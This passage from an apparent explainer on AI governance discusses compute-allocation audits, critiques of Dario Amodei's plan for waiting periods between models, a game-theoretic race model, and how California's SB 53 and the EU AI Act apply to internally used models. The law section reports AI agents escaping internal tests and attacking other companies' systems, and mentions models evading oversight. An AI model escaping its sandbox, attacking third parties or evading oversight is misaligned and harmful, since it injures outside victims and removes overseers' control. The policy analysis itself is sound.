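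Auditors would also need to check how companies allocated their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, needs this kind of audit. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

Some critics think Amodei's plan falls far short of what the danger requires. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to go from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely powerful AI. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, six 14-day waits would gain Anthropic only 84 days, and six 90-day waits would gain 540 days,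 or about a year and a half.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even a year or two would not be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. A slowdown of many years would outlast America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

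Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument depends mainly on this belief about safety. His plan is reasonable if a year or two of careful work is enough to make AI safe, but if it takes a decade, delaying each model by a few months won't help much.

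Other critics suspect that the plan serves Anthropic's interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that benefits the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion has some basis, because a large company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much.

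But a waiting period is an odd choice for a leading company that wants to hold back its rivals. The burden grows with the improvement from one model to the next, so it falls most heavily on whoever is making the largest advances. A small company that never trains a frontier model would never have to wait. The charge of holding back rivals is more convincing against rules that require expensive paperwork, and exempting smaller developers, as Anthropic's policy recommends, would partly answer it.

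### The cost of stopping alone

The most serious objection to a pause by one company is that it may only change which company leads. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those that stopped will lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the newest models.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a lead affects safety. Two teams race to build powerful AI. Each chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus s wins. Each team values winning safely at 1, a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

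Suppose the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. The rival can overtake it by choosing caution just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as s > Δ / e. The leader can therefore afford a caution level of at most Δ / e, or 1 if that is smaller. If the lead is 0.2 and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. If e falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50%. A pause that cost the leader half its lead would cut both figures in half unless it taught the leader how to build AI more safely.

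The model assumes that one team wins everything, that caution always slows a team down, and that the teams know each other's capabilities. Real companies can share a market, and safer AI systems may sell better. Still, the model suggests that reducing hostility between competitors can improve safety as much as giving the careful one a larger lead. In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

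A pause can also become safer or riskier when a rival notices it quickly. Suppose laboratory A is 60 days ahead of laboratory B when it stops. If B is willing to stop too and notices after ten days, A loses only ten days of its lead. If B takes 90 days to notice, A has already fallen behind. Faster detection therefore makes it safer for A to stop first. But if B cares mainly about winning, it learns sooner that 60 days of hard work would put it in front, and may drop its own precautions to get there. A needs to see B's response just as quickly so it can resume work before losing the lead.

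This is one reason for the interest in verification technology. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether a slowdown in one country simply hands the lead to another. Chinese companies learn from the output of American models and could steal American companies' methods or model weights, so slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy. China would therefore gain less ground during an American slowdown, but how much less is unclear.

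### What the law reaches

Most AI law applies when a company offers a model to the public, but much of the risk from research agents arises before then. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is an exception. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks.

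SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Anthropic's larger models can still give it duties under the law, but the rules for frontier models may not cover some highly capable systems.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

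Lawyers disagree about how this applies to agents that escaped from internal tests and attacked other companies' systems. Some argue that the research exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web. The arguments against this are that the attacks had real victims and that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its main pretraining run. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

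A narrow reading of the exemption could make useful research much slower, and the loop would be impractical if every experiment in a 700-run weekend needed its own legal assessment. Regulators could avoid this by assessing the agent's permissions and sandbox once, and again only when those changed. A broad reading would not hinder research, but it could leave a company's most powerful model outside the Act for as long as the company kept it internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. A model like that could help build its successors for months without ever going on the market.
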